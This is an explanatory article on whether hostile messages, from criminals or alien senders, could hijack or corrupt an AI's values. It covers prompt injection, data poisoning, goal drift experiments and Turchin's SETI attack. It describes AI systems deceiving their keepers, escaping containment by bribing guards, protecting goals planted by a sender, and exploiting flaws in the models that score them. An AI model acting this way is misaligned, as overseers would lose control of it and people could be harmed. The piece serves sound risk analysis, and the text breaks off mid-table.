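# Information hazards from adversarial messages that could corrupt an AI's values

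## What it means for a message to corrupt an AI's values

An adversarial message is one designed to make the receiver act against its own interests or values. Writers on AI safety and on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI, which mostly means listening for signals) have asked whether such a message could take over an AI or change its goals. In the simplest version of the worry, an AI that serves its makers well reads a transmission from a far more capable mind, perhaps an alien one, and from then on serves the sender.

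Nobody has received such a transmission, and everything written about alien senders is speculation. But hostile text aimed at today's AI systems is real, and researchers experiment with it.

### Sender, channel, payload, receiver

The scenario has four parts that can vary independently. One is the sender, which might be an alien civilisation, a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than humans in nearly every field) or an ordinary criminal. The sender's knowledge of the receiver matters as well as its skill. A criminal can often buy access to the model he means to attack and test many versions of his text on it, while a civilisation a thousand light-years away has to write for a machine it has never seen.

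The channel is whatever carries the message, such as a radio signal, a web page, an email attachment or a batch of training documents. The payload is the part of the message that produces the effect, and a message may have none. In *Beyond the Beacon*, the radio astronomer Garrett (2026) distinguishes a beacon, which conveys only that somebody is transmitting, from an information-rich signal, which contains recoverable data, images or machine-readable material. Observers may not know for years which they have found, because a plain carrier wave could accompany a weaker, richer signal that only more sensitive observations would detect.

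Payloads differ so much that it is risky to argue about them all at once. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) discusses, in a few pages, a threat to blow up the Sun, a long text that demoralises its readers, compressed data that nobody can unpack without running the sender's code, and a complete AI. A threat works only if the recipient believes it, while code can work on any system that executes it, whatever the recipient believes.

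In most SETI writing, the receiver is human. Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* describes the best-developed version, a "SETI attack" in which a signal induces its human receivers to build and run a hostile AI. That AI arrives in the signal with the sender's goals already in it, so no AI on Earth has its values changed. A different scenario, in which an AI reads the message, has become easier to imagine. Garrett expects the decoding of an information-rich signal to rely heavily on machine learning, so a machine could well be the first reader.

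### What counts as an AI's values

An AI's values, as the term is used here, are whatever its choices consistently promote. This definition leaves open whether a machine really wants anything. Economists treat human preferences in much the same way when they infer them from what people buy and ignore what people say they like.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, applied the idea to 20 language models from 10 providers. They offered each model pairs of tasks and made it carry out the one it picked. The choices followed stable patterns. Models took the short version of a dull job, such as alphabetical sorting, more often than the short version of a creative one, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. More capable models were also more coherent, meaning they less often preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A.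 This matters for corruption because an agent with such circular preferences has no settled values for a message to change. However, several models leaned towards an option because of its position in the pair, and the researchers had to remove that effect statistically.

An AI's choices are better evidence of its values than what it says about them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 3,000 dilemmas that set 16 values against one another, and ranked the values by how often the models favoured each one. The two models that were also asked directly about their values, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both placed privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices. Across all 16 values, their stated and revealed rankings correlated slightly negatively (−0.115 and −0.318). By the stricter standard of Wang and colleagues, even these choices are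 hypothetical, because the models named actions without having to carry them out. *Values in the Wild* (2025) found a milder gap in real conversations with Claude. The values Claude stated outright tended to be ones like intellectual honesty, while the most common values overall were professional ones that showed in how it did the work. An AI with corrupted values might therefore still state its old ones, so a check would have to compare its choices before and after the message.

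Value corruption is a lasting change in an agent's aims that the agent or its makers would have rejected beforehand. This definition excludes ordinary retraining, because the makers want that change. It includes cases where a message's argument is so persuasive that the AI is afterwards glad to have changed its mind, if the AI or its makers would have refused the change in advance.

### Four outcomes that look alike

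Suppose an AI manages a hospital's supplies. One morning it processes a file from outside, and by evening it is sending the hospital's antibiotics to a warehouse that the file's sender controls. Any of four different events could have caused this, and they would all look the same to the staff on the loading dock.

The file may have contained a program that locked the supply AI out after a technician, or the AI itself, started it. In that case the supply AI has been replaced, but its values haven't changed. A clean copy from the backup would look after the wards as before, provided the staff can still remove the new program from the machine.

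The file might instead contain a line telling the AI to redirect the antibiotics, which the AI mistakes for an order from the hospital. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an AI treats text in its input as an instruction even though its user did not give it. The sender has hijacked the AI, meaning that it temporarily acts for the sender but its lasting values don't change. Once someone deletes the file and starts a new session, the AI sends the antibiotics to the wards again.

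A subtler file would report, in convincing detail, that a fire has forced the hospital to move its patients to the warehouse, without giving any orders. The AI would then ship antibiotics there because it would still be trying to get them to patients. A phone call from the head nurse would correct its false belief.

Suppose finally that the file is gone, the AI knows where the patients are, and nobody is instructing it, but it keeps supplying the warehouse because that is now what its choices promote. Only in this case have its values changed. New facts don't change its behavior, and repair may be harder too. Writers on AI safety expect goal-directed agents to protect their present goals from change, a tendency they call goal-content integrity, and by this stage the AI would be protecting the sender's goals.

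The literature often doesn't distinguish these cases. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes goal hijacking as an attack that alters an agent's objectives, and gives the example of an agent that is meant to summarise a document but is made to slip in advertisements. The description implies that the agent's values have changed, but in the example they probably haven't, since nothing suggests that the agent would go on advertising once the attacker's text was removed from its input.

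An attacker can also exploit an AI without changing its aims. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes how the research nonprofit trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo was still playing to win. FAR.AI attributes much of the weakness of such systems to incompetence, and notes that KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting. This case is closest to the false belief about the fire.

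An attacker can also exploit the values an AI already has. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values and found that coding agents readily dropped instructions that went against strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. Comments in the code were enough to apply the pressure. An attacker who can add to the code could therefore invent a security problem to make the agent ignore legitimate instructions, without changing the agent's concern for security.

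These distinctions matter a great deal to the hospital for repair, since each case calls for a different fix, but they matter less as a measure of harm. FAR.AI would count the problem of hostile input as solved even if attackers could temporarily divert most of an AI's resources, as long as they caused no permanent damage and eventually ran out of new ways to attack. A hijacking that leaves a ward without antibiotics for two days may not meet the condition about permanent damage, even if the hijacking ended on the second evening.

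A false belief is also hard to distinguish from a changed value in a value learner, an AI that is uncertain what it should value and infers it from evidence such as human words and actions. If a message convinces such an AI that its makers always wanted the warehouse stocked, its working aim changes along with the belief. Its deeper aim of doing what its makers want survives, but this offers little protection while the sender controls the evidence the AI relies on.

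### Run, read, learned from, reasoned about

An outside party could corrupt an AI's values in four ways. It could send a program, which takes effect when a computer runs it, or a text, which takes effect when an AI reads it and lets it shape what it does next. It could also supply material that developers train a model on. Training changes the model's weights (its internal numbers), and those changes remain after the material is gone. Finally, a distant mind could have an effect without sending anything, if the AI reasons about what that mind would do and changes its own conduct in response.

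Running a hostile program leads most naturally to replacement. No one disputes that malicious programs can seize computers, but the argument that an alien program could do so depends on several things being true at once. Turchin's premises include an AI small enough to transmit, and civilisations close enough to signal each other but too far apart to visit. Garrett, who considers the same literature, calls executing machine-readable content the more speculative case.

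*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text that a language model reads can draw it away from its assigned goal. The models managed a simulated fund under orders to maximise profit, while news items and messages from stakeholders pressed them to favour low emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its orders. The other models were then given the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had strayed, and continued from there. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their orders in the first test, mostly continued to stray, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to maximising profit. The models were not retrained between the two tests, so the text they were given accounts for the difference.

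That is good evidence that reading alone can redirect an AI, but no evidence that its values changed, because the experiment did not test what the models did once the transcript was gone. "Drift" in this work means distance from the instructions, which is not always a turn for the worse. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room where the models were instructed to put insured patients first and pressured to put the sickest first, and many people would call drift in that setting an improvement. In the trading test, the text that led the stronger models astray came from a weaker one, so a sender need not be more capable than the receiver. No experiment can yet test how much more a superintelligent sender could do, because no superintelligence exists.

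Learning most plainly affects a model's values, since it changes the model itself. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change the trained model. Researchers have tried this on real systems. Learning can also go wrong without an attacker. Developers often train a model by having a second model score its answers, and FAR.AI points out that the first model then earns reward for exploiting flaws in the scorer. The training therefore partly teaches the model to find those flaws.

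The reasoning route relies only on argument. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on the AI safety wiki Arbital, describes a hypothetical remote superintelligence that simulates many copies of an AI, so that the AI cannot tell whether it is one of them. If the AI cares about the wishes of the person typing its instructions, it may conclude that the superintelligence probably invented that person, and act accordingly. The immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. A commenter below the article thought that simple safeguards would probably deal with the problem and that other failures deserved attention first. Another reply raised a worse possibility, that the superintelligence might actually run the copies because simulation takes few resources, which would make the AI's belief correct.

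### Whether a hostile message is an information hazard

Whether a message is true matters here because people usually discuss such dangers as "information hazards", a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom deliberately left out false information because he thought many of the ways it hurts people were obvious, and asked instead how true information can do harm. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

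A hostile message fits this definition only loosely. The file about the hospital fire is a lie, and the bait in a SETI attack may well be one too. Hippke and Learned note that the threat to the Sun in their example could cause panic whether or not it was true. Other payloads cannot be true or false. A program is a list of operations, and the line that redirects the antibiotics is a command. Bostrom explicitly excludes commands, so he does not count the harm a dictator does by ordering an invasion as an information hazard.

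One entry in Bostrom's own catalogue of hazards covers harm to the behaviour of a non-human information system from the inputs it receives, and his examples include a computer virus that infects an AI's operating system. The entry doesn't require the inputs to be true, which fits poorly with his definition of an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information. Even a false message is true information in one sense once somebody has recorded it, because it is a fact that these bits arrived, and whoever publishes them enables a stranger to run them. For adversarial messages, the broader usage, which covers any risk of harm from spreading information, is more workable.

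Garrett recommends Bostrom's catalogue to SETI researchers as a more proportionate guide than presuming that a message should go unread. The dangers he puts first are that people could misread a harmless signal or act on an incorrect decoding, neither of which requires a hostile sender.

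## Hostile programs sent by radio from another civilisation

In 1961 the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a television serial by the astrophysicist Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot. In the story, scientists receive a radio message from the Andromeda galaxy, find that it contains instructions for an advanced computer, and build it. The computer then gives them instructions for making a living being in the form of a young woman, and uses her to try to take over humanity. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, Cooper (2026) points out how early this was, as astronomers had carried out the first radio search for alien signals only the year before.

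The plot already contains much of the later argument. The sender doesn't have to travel or break into anything, because people build the machine themselves. Their suspicions give way to greed for the technology it offers. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec added reproduction. In his version, as Turchin summarises it, people download an artificially intelligent program that promises them great opportunities. The program deceives its hosts, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys the hosts, and uses the planet's resources to send copies to other worlds.

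The theme recurs in film, television and novels. In the film *Species* (1995), aliens seem friendly because they send a recipe for limitless fuel, but they also send a blueprint for alien DNA. In the recent television series *Pluribus*, a repeating 78-second signal describes an RNA virus that joins almost everyone on Earth into one mind. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), by contrast, the message is not an attack. The characters worry about the machine they have been told how to build, but decide that aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth, and the machine turns out to be a means of transport.

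The idea entered the scientific literature through Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, who had co-written a novel on the subject in 1970. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan (2004) compared hostile signals with biological contamination from space, which scientists recognise as a remote possibility, and proposed that astronomers decontaminate the signals they receive. He was particularly concerned about SETI@home, a project in which millions of volunteers had, since 1999, let their home computers process radio telescope data, because anything harmful in the data would reach machines all over the world.

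### A virus for a computer nobody has seen

The main objection, which Carrigan himself reported, is that the logic and code of Earth's computers are too idiosyncratic for an alien program to penetrate. Programmers made the same point when the press took up his warning in 2005. The security firm F-Secure imagined aliens 25 light-years away who saw our first television broadcasts, decided to attack, and sent a virus in 1980. For the virus to work when it arrived in 2005, they would have had to predict the design of computers 25 years ahead.

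Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, tried to quantify the difficulty in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. He had directed the security area of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Leech considered the buffer overflow, the flaw that human hackers exploited most often according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). A program reserves a stretch of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. If the program doesn't check the length of the input, an overlong message spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction the computer will execute. An attacker who overwrites that address with the right value can make the computer run instructions hidden in the data.

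Leech gave the aliens every advantage he could think of, assuming they know that we use binary, group bits in eights, and have memory addresses about 32 bits long. He estimated that they would still face about 100 million possible memory layouts and a billion possible addresses, so a single attempt would have about a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of succeeding. Sending every combination at 100,000 bits a second would take about 80 million years. A successful attempt would only make the computer jump to the attacker's data, which must also contain a working program in the instruction set of an unknown processor. When Leech also required an 800-byte program that could spread and then do damage, the odds fell to about 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁸.

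That last number shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it assumes the aliens compose their program at random. A sender who somehow knew the instruction set would face nearly none of that improbability. Leech has a stronger argument, which is that human attackers study the program they want to break, or at least test how it responds to input. A sender many light-years away can do neither in any useful time, however clever it is.

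The objection works against a virus, which has to exploit a particular flaw in a particular machine, but not against a Trojan horse, which its victims let in themselves. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), which summarised Carrigan's second paper, commented that Carrigan should have drawn this distinction. The reader added that if a signal behaved like a virus, that would be strong evidence that it came from Earth. Turchin similarly finds it implausible that an alien program could infect our computers unaided, but thinks human help would be easy to get.

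### Turchin's attack, stage by stage

In Turchin's scenario, the sender doesn't need to know anything about our computers, because it describes a computer of its own and lets humans translate. Humans first notice a beacon, designed to be visibly artificial from very far away. It could be a star inside a Dyson sphere, a shell of structures that collect the star's light. An earlier version of the paper, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, describes a sphere that opens and closes holes or mirrors so that the whole star blinks every few minutes. It could not blink much faster, because light takes minutes to cross so large an object and the flashes from different openings would blur together.

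A much weaker radio transmitter near the beacon sends the data as a stream of zeros and ones. It repeats the whole message so that listeners can fill gaps and remove noise. Astronomers who noticed the beacon would very probably look for such a channel. When the star KIC 8462852 dimmed in a strange pattern, astronomers checked it for radio signals.

The message starts with pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with a recognisable marker at the end of each line. Turchin argues that pictures are likely to work because eyes have evolved independently at least 50 times on Earth, and he has "no doubt" that the receivers would recognise them. In A Sign in Space, an exercise Garrett describes, the organisers transmitted a simulated alien message and released it for the public to decode. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but they took another year to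 find the image in it, a diagram of amino acids, even though both senders and receivers were human. A real sender could repeat the message and include easier lessons, so the delay doesn't refute Turchin, but his certainty is misplaced.

The message then teaches circuit symbols by showing a photograph of a transistor, resistor or capacitor beside its symbol. Turchin reasons that anybody who can build a radio receiver knows these parts. This step is weak, since another civilisation's components might look nothing like ours, but the attack may not need it. A computer is also a mathematical object, and the sender could teach it through worked examples. Humans have already designed a message of this sort, called CosmicOS. It has only four symbols, and its readers are supposed to understand it mainly by running it as a program.

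With the symbols in place, the sender transmits plans for a simple computer. Turchin suggests a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, and says that six commands and a few tens of transistors would be enough. Such a machine is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Programmers could simulate it on an ordinary computer instead of building it. To avoid a severe loss of speed, the message might begin with a short program that sets up a faster machine to run the main program.

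The main program comes next, and it is the only part essential to the attack. Turchin imagines a "seed AI", a minimal program that can learn and improve itself without changing its primary goal. Garrett mentions a related idea from the writer McConnell, who anticipated that a message might contain what we would now call another civilisation's large language model. Decoding errors are also easier to detect in a program than in a picture, because a wrongly decoded program will usually fail to run, while two different readings of a picture may both look sensible.

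The receivers need a reason to run the program, so the message includes bait. The senders may describe their AI honestly as an AI and lie only about its purpose, offering it as a cure for disease and energy shortages. They may promise the first receiver power over all the others. They may warn of an enemy and invite humanity to join a protective alliance that requires the computer, or offer a connection to a galactic internet. Turchin accepts that such an offer could be sincere, but the receivers would have no easy way to tell.

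Rivalry between countries could lead one of them to run the program with almost no bait. If one country had the message and swore not to run the program, other countries could not check that it was keeping its word. In the earlier version of the paper, Turchin suggests that they would take the oath as a sign that the country had already gained something enormous. Each would then have a motive to run the program before the others did. He adds that if tens of thousands of people had access to the message, somebody would run the program out of curiosity.

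Garrett also thinks such competition is plausible, although he is concerned more with a valuable message than a hostile one. Other scholars have argued that no state could monopolise communication with aliens. Garrett replies that there would still be an incentive to compete, because many parties can receive the same signal and race to be first to use what it contains. He also adds companies to Turchin's list of rivals. Some own the computing power, AI systems and even ground stations they would need, and they have no duty to disclose what they find.

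To explain what the program could do once it is running and has internet access, Turchin relies on arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom that a superhuman AI could deceive its keepers and acquire money, workers and laboratories. In his example, an AI promises its owner immortality, asks for biological data and then a laboratory, and ends up controlling engineered microbes. Once secure, it turns the matter of the solar system into transmitters and sends the original message on to the next victims.

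Turchin says that each stage is logically convincing, but the attack fails if any essential stage fails. If there were eight independent stages, each with an 80% chance of working, the attack would succeed about 17% of the time. However, this is only one route, and Turchin points out that an attacker needs just one that works.

### How much a radio signal can carry

Turchin proposes a data channel of 100 bits a second and says it would deliver around 1 gigabit in a year. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the channel would actually deliver about 3.2 gigabits, or roughly 400 megabytes. Whether that is enough to send a dangerous AI depends on how large such an AI has to be.

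In the earlier version of his paper, Turchin put the size of a seed AI at hundreds of kilobytes. To support this, he compared it to a human baby, whose brain-related genes he estimated at 15 megabytes or less. Today's AI systems are far larger. A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits. Carrigan assumed a much faster channel than Turchin did, about 100,000 bits a second according to Leech, which would greatly shorten the time needed to send such a model.

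| Payload | Time at 100 bits a second | Time at 100,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI of 500 kilobytes | 11 hours | 40 seconds |
| Genes for a brain, 15 megabytes | 2 weeks | 20 minutes |
| Desktop operating system, 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years | 22 hours |
| Model with a trillion 8-bit weights | 2,500 years | 2.5 years |

At Turchin's rate, the attack works only if the AI is small. A civilisation that kept its telescope on the same source for 50 years and recorded every bit would have about 20 gigabytes, enough for one full copy of a model with 20 billion weights. Turchin thinks that civilisations are vulnerable for only a few decades, between their first radio telescopes and their first powerful AI, so a message that takes 2,500 years to arrive would miss almost every civilisation while it was vulnerable.

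The comparison with the baby doesn't establish that a small AI is possible, because a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the baby then spends years learning from its surroundings. But it does suggest a way to shorten the message. The program that trains a large model is far smaller than the model, so the sender could transmit the learning procedure and leave the receivers to supply the data and the computers. The attacker would then have a new problem, because the AI would learn from human material but still have to end up with the sender's goals. That is why the definition of a seed AI includes a primary goal that doesn't change. Nobody has shown how to write such a goal into a few hundred kilobytes so that it survives everything the AI learns afterwards. A civilisation millions of years ahead of us may know how, and the size estimate depends on the assumption that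 it does.

A faster channel avoids the problem, but only if the sender is near or very powerful. Leech accepts Carrigan's rate for two dishes the size of the Arecibo telescope, 305 metres across, and cites a thesis on signals from civilisations within a few dozen light-years. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, and the achievable data rate for a weak signal is roughly proportional to its strength. If the same two dishes managed 100,000 bits a second over 30 light-years, they would manage about 10 bits a second over 3,000. Carrigan had nearby senders in mind. In 2003 he noted that about 400 stars lay within 50 light-years, close enough for a civilisation there to have heard our early broadcasts and replied. Turchin's senders are much further away, so they would need much larger transmitters than Carrigan's. He considers even KIC 8462852, which he places 1,600 light-years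 from Earth, too close for an attack of this kind.

Turchin proposes that a civilisation could send a message to other galaxies by enclosing a billion stars in its own galaxy in Dyson spheres and using each star as a pixel in a picture. He says the picture would hold about 1 gigabyte, but that would require 256 distinguishable levels of brightness per star. If each star were either bright or dark, the picture would hold 1 gigabit, an eighth as much. No present telescope can separate a billion individual stars in a galaxy billions of light-years away, so humanity could not yet read such a message.

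### Whether self-copying messages come to dominate

Turchin argues that a message that makes its receivers send it again will become more common than one that doesn't, even if few civilisations want to send a hostile program. Humanity spends less than a million dollars a year on deliberate messages to aliens, about one hundred-millionth of its resources. An infected civilisation would spend much of its resources on sending, and Turchin concludes that it would produce around ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If a galaxy held ten million healthy civilisations and one infected one, the first message we found would be as likely to come from the infected civilisation as from all the healthy ones combined.

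The arithmetic gives a ratio of ten million if the infected civilisation devotes about a tenth of its resources to sending messages. The figure for healthy civilisations is less certain, because it is based on one civilisation that has barely started sending them. If healthy civilisations eventually devoted one part in 10,000 of their resources to messages, the ratio would drop to one thousand. Turchin thinks a large change is unlikely but gives no evidence. The ratio also counts only deliberate messages, but astronomers might first detect radar, stray broadcasts or waste heat, none of which has to carry a program.

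There is a further assumption in his statement that one civilisation has to start the process only once. An infection spreads only if each case causes more than one new case on average. Here that average is the product of three quantities:

*R = n × T × p*

where *n* is the number of vulnerable civilisations that arise within range each year, *T* is how many years a transmitter keeps running, and *p* is the fraction of those civilisations that receive the message and run it successfully. Nobody knows any of these values. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one vulnerable civilisation arises within range every 100,000 years and that transmitters last a million years. If half of the ten candidates succumb, each infection leads to five more and the process takes off. If one in twenty succumbs, the average is one half and the process dies out. The short period of vulnerability matters here,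 because a civilisation that is listening at the wrong stage of its history doesn't count.

Turchin also suggests that competition between such messages would favour the most effective. He calculates that 5 billion years would allow 50 rounds of copying between civilisations 100 million light-years apart. But natural selection also needs variation, and an AI that wanted to preserve its goals would presumably check its copies for errors, so the message might hardly change in 50 rounds. Selection could still work on messages that started out different. Turchin acknowledges that strong selection should have filled the sky with powerful signals from many sources, and that their absence counts against his argument.

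Selection favours any message that gets copied, hostile or not, so a friendly message with a request to pass it on would spread too. Turchin's argument therefore needs the additional claim that seizing a civilisation's resources produces many more copies than a polite request would. That is plausible, given the amounts of energy involved, but civilisations that recognise a hostile message will refuse to run it, while they might willingly forward a harmless one.

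### Slow ships, distant senders and early deaths

A hostile civilisation that could reach Earth soon after its first signal would gain little from sending a program. Turchin's argument therefore depends on travel being slow or civilisations being very far apart. He describes two situations that would suit an attack. In one, nobody can cross interstellar space, AI is only somewhat more capable than humans, and many civilisations in our galaxy try to influence one another by radio. In the other, superintelligent AI exists, ships travel at 10–50% of the speed of light, and galaxy-sized civilisations lie around 100 million light-years apart.

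Turchin's argument also requires most young civilisations to die out. Sending a signal is worthwhile only if it reaches new victims often enough, so young civilisations have to be common. But if most of them survived and matured, there would be many advanced civilisations, the nearest would be close to us, and its ships would arrive soon after its signals. Young civilisations can be common while mature ones are rare only if something usually destroys them before they mature. Turchin notes that finding a hostile message would therefore be evidence that civilisations at our stage seldom last.

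This condition becomes harder to meet as the infection spreads. Every infected civilisation becomes a sender with a powerful AI that could also build ships. The distance from any young civilisation to the nearest sender therefore shrinks, and a signal has less advantage over physical travel.

The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have modelled civilisations that expand rapidly and visibly transform the space they occupy. Suppose such a civilisation starts to expand and to broadcast at the same moment. Its broadcasts fill a sphere that grows at the speed of light, *c*, while its settlements fill a smaller sphere that grows at a lower speed, *v*. Anyone between the two surfaces can receive the broadcasts but hasn't yet met the civilisation. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, this outer shell makes up a fraction 1 − (*v*/*c*)³ of the larger sphere, so the faster the civilisation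 expands, the smaller the fraction.

If a civilisation expands at half the speed of light, the shell contains 87.5% of the volume that its broadcasts have reached. At 90% the figure is 27%, and at 99% it is only 3%. So if expansion is slow, a young civilisation within reach of an expanding one will probably hear from it long before it arrives, and a broadcast could disable future competitors using few resources. If expansion is nearly as fast as light, few civilisations are ever in the shell. Turchin concedes that the attack he describes becomes useless if intergalactic travel close to the speed of light is possible, but adds that we cannot yet be sure where the physical limits are.

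Even slow expansion leaves a difficulty, because anyone in the shell should be able to see the civilisation as well as hear it. In Hanson's model, the transformed region would typically take up more of our sky than the full Moon, but astronomers have seen nothing of the kind. Hanson and his colleagues take this as a sign that expansion is fast, at more than half the speed of light, since many observers would have a long time to see slow expanders. On that reading, the lack of any sighting also makes a hostile broadcast less likely.

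The danger remains only if an expanding civilisation could change whole galaxies in ways that our instruments miss. This is possible, since nobody knows what its engineering would look like. But a civilisation that controlled even one galaxy would have enough energy for a beacon that we could detect across most of the observable universe. We have detected no such beacon, so if the civilisation exists, it apparently isn't trying to attract everyone's attention.

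A careful attacker might prefer a signal that only a civilisation with modern computers would find. If Karl Jansky had picked up an alien program when he first detected radio waves from space in 1932, nobody could have run it, and scientists would have had decades to study it and grow suspicious. This strategy is coherent, but it abandons the conspicuous beacon that begins Turchin's sequence. It also explains the absence of evidence by assuming a sender who avoids leaving any, and the same assumption could explain a lack of evidence for almost any imagined danger.

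*Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) estimates that radio surveys have covered only a modest percentage of the few hundred thousand nearby stars worth observing, and warns that the signals may be faint. The silence so far is therefore only weak evidence against faint transmissions from within our own galaxy, though it is stronger evidence against the bright beacons that Turchin describes. The same paper treats the absence of alien probes in the solar system as strong evidence that no alien civilisation has passed close to Earth in the past 2 billion years. Slow or impossible travel, which Turchin's scenario requires, would explain that absence, but so would a lack of civilisations nearby.

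### The doubts of Shostak and others

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, has rejected the danger for more than twenty years, on several grounds. In *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a 2003 Space.com article, he pointed out that radio searches average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes. This makes a faint steady signal easier to find but removes any message in it, and he compared it to a filter that screens out microbes. He acknowledged that searches for laser flashes lack this protection. Averaging would have been a good answer to Carrigan's worry about SETI@home, but it does not answer Turchin, because astronomers who had found an artificial signal would immediately build or borrow equipment to recover its content.

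In the same article, Shostak doubted that beings so far ahead of us would regard us as suitable targets. Leech similarly remarked that aliens much cleverer than humans would find better things to do than attack a neighbour's computers. Both are guesses about motive, and they are somewhat persuasive if the sender singles out Earth, but less so if an automatic broadcast goes to everyone and uses whoever answers as raw material.

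Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, responded to Hippke and Learned's claim that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. He argued mainly that we probably wouldn't understand such a message. He wrote that a real one would mean as little to us as a digital television signal would have meant to the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi, and so was unlikely to be a Trojan horse. The comparison fits a signal that we overhear, because digital television engineers never tried to make themselves clear to Marconi. An attacker who depends on human translators, however, has every reason to begin with something simple. Still, people took a year to decode a single human-made image in A Sign in Space, which suggests that Shostak is right about the difficulty.

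SETI researchers do not all agree about the threat. The io9 feature *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* presented it as very real, based on interviews with the astronomers Andrew Siemion and Milan Ćirković. In January 2026 Garrett told Cooper that the concern was legitimate. Cooper thinks that listening carries a small risk without being dangerous, much like crossing a road with care, and that an alien AI would be far more worrying than an alien virus. Neither man quantifies the risk. A defensible figure would need estimates of how common civilisations are, how fast they travel and how many die young, and we have at most one example for each of these.

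Turchin concludes that the combinations of conditions his attack requires are "not very probable" and that the risk may count as minor, although the harm could be human extinction. He also holds that if SETI ever succeeds, there is a significant chance that the signal will carry a hostile AI. These claims are compatible because the first is about the chance of ever receiving such a message, while the second assumes that a message has arrived. The second claim depends almost entirely on the selection argument. Someone who rejects that argument can still agree with Turchin that an unknown program from space might be dangerous, but has no reason to think that most such programs would be.

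## Whether a message can be shown to be safe before it is run

Carrigan proposed using isolated computers to check an untrusted program from space before running it. Hippke and Learned replied that no such check can give certainty, because complex messages need computers, which execute code, and no way of confining hostile code is perfect.

### The case against decontamination

Some messages pose no technical danger. Hippke and Learned cite a test message that an astronomer released as a puzzle in 2017. It had 1,902,341 bits, which is 7 × 359 × 757, so a reader could guess that it held seven pictures of 359 by 757 dots. People could print such pictures and study them on paper, so any harm would have to come from what the pictures meant.

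A longer message would be impractical to read without a computer. Hippke and Learned point out that even TeX, the system mathematicians use to typeset equations, is a complete programming language, so a document written in it could contain a virus. A sender would probably also compress a long message to save transmission time. The receivers would then have to run the sender's decompression procedure, which might take billions of steps. They couldn't inspect the contents first because, as Garrett notes, highly compressed data can be practically indistinguishable from noise.

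This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because carrying out someone's instructions doesn't give them control of the computer. The receivers would write the decompression program themselves, from the sender's description, and could restrict it to reading the message and writing to a single file. Web browsers routinely run strangers' programs under similar restrictions. A mistake in the receivers' program might let the message do more, but Leech's objection to alien viruses applies here too, since a distant sender cannot study that program.

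Hippke and Learned have a better argument for the case where the unpacked message is an AI. They argue that even if the computer were perfectly sealed, the AI would get out through the people around it. They imagine a small government group that runs the AI on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy the experiment. The group has to talk to the AI, since otherwise there would be no point in running it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing power, which seems reasonable, and the group starts trading with it. The cure may turn out to be a blueprint for tiny machines that nobody understands. A guard with a dying daughter may accept a private offer, or news may leak and a movement may form to free the AI.

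Hippke and Learned (2018) conclude that receivers can only destroy a complex message or accept the risk. But they judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *Malware from Space* (2018) objected that they never explain how they weigh a very small chance against a terrible outcome.

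### How the risk of escape adds up

Hippke and Learned write that if the chance of escape in any single period is not zero, the AI "will be free at some point of time". If the chance of escape is *p* each day, and doesn't depend on what happened on earlier days, the chance of at least one escape in *n* days is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 0.001, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. Over ten years it is 97%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods.

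But the conclusion requires the experiment to continue indefinitely, and the group could stop it. If they ran the AI for 30 days and then used the bombs, the chance of escape would be 3%. The conclusion also requires the daily risk not to fall too fast. If the risk on day *k* is *pₖ*, and no single day makes escape certain, then escape is certain in the long run only if the sum *p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …* grows without limit. If the risk halved every day, it would never reach zero, but the sum here would never exceed 0.002, so the AI would probably stay in its box forever.

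| Daily risk, starting at 0.001 | 30 days | 1 year | 10 years | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 3% | 31% | 97% | 100% |
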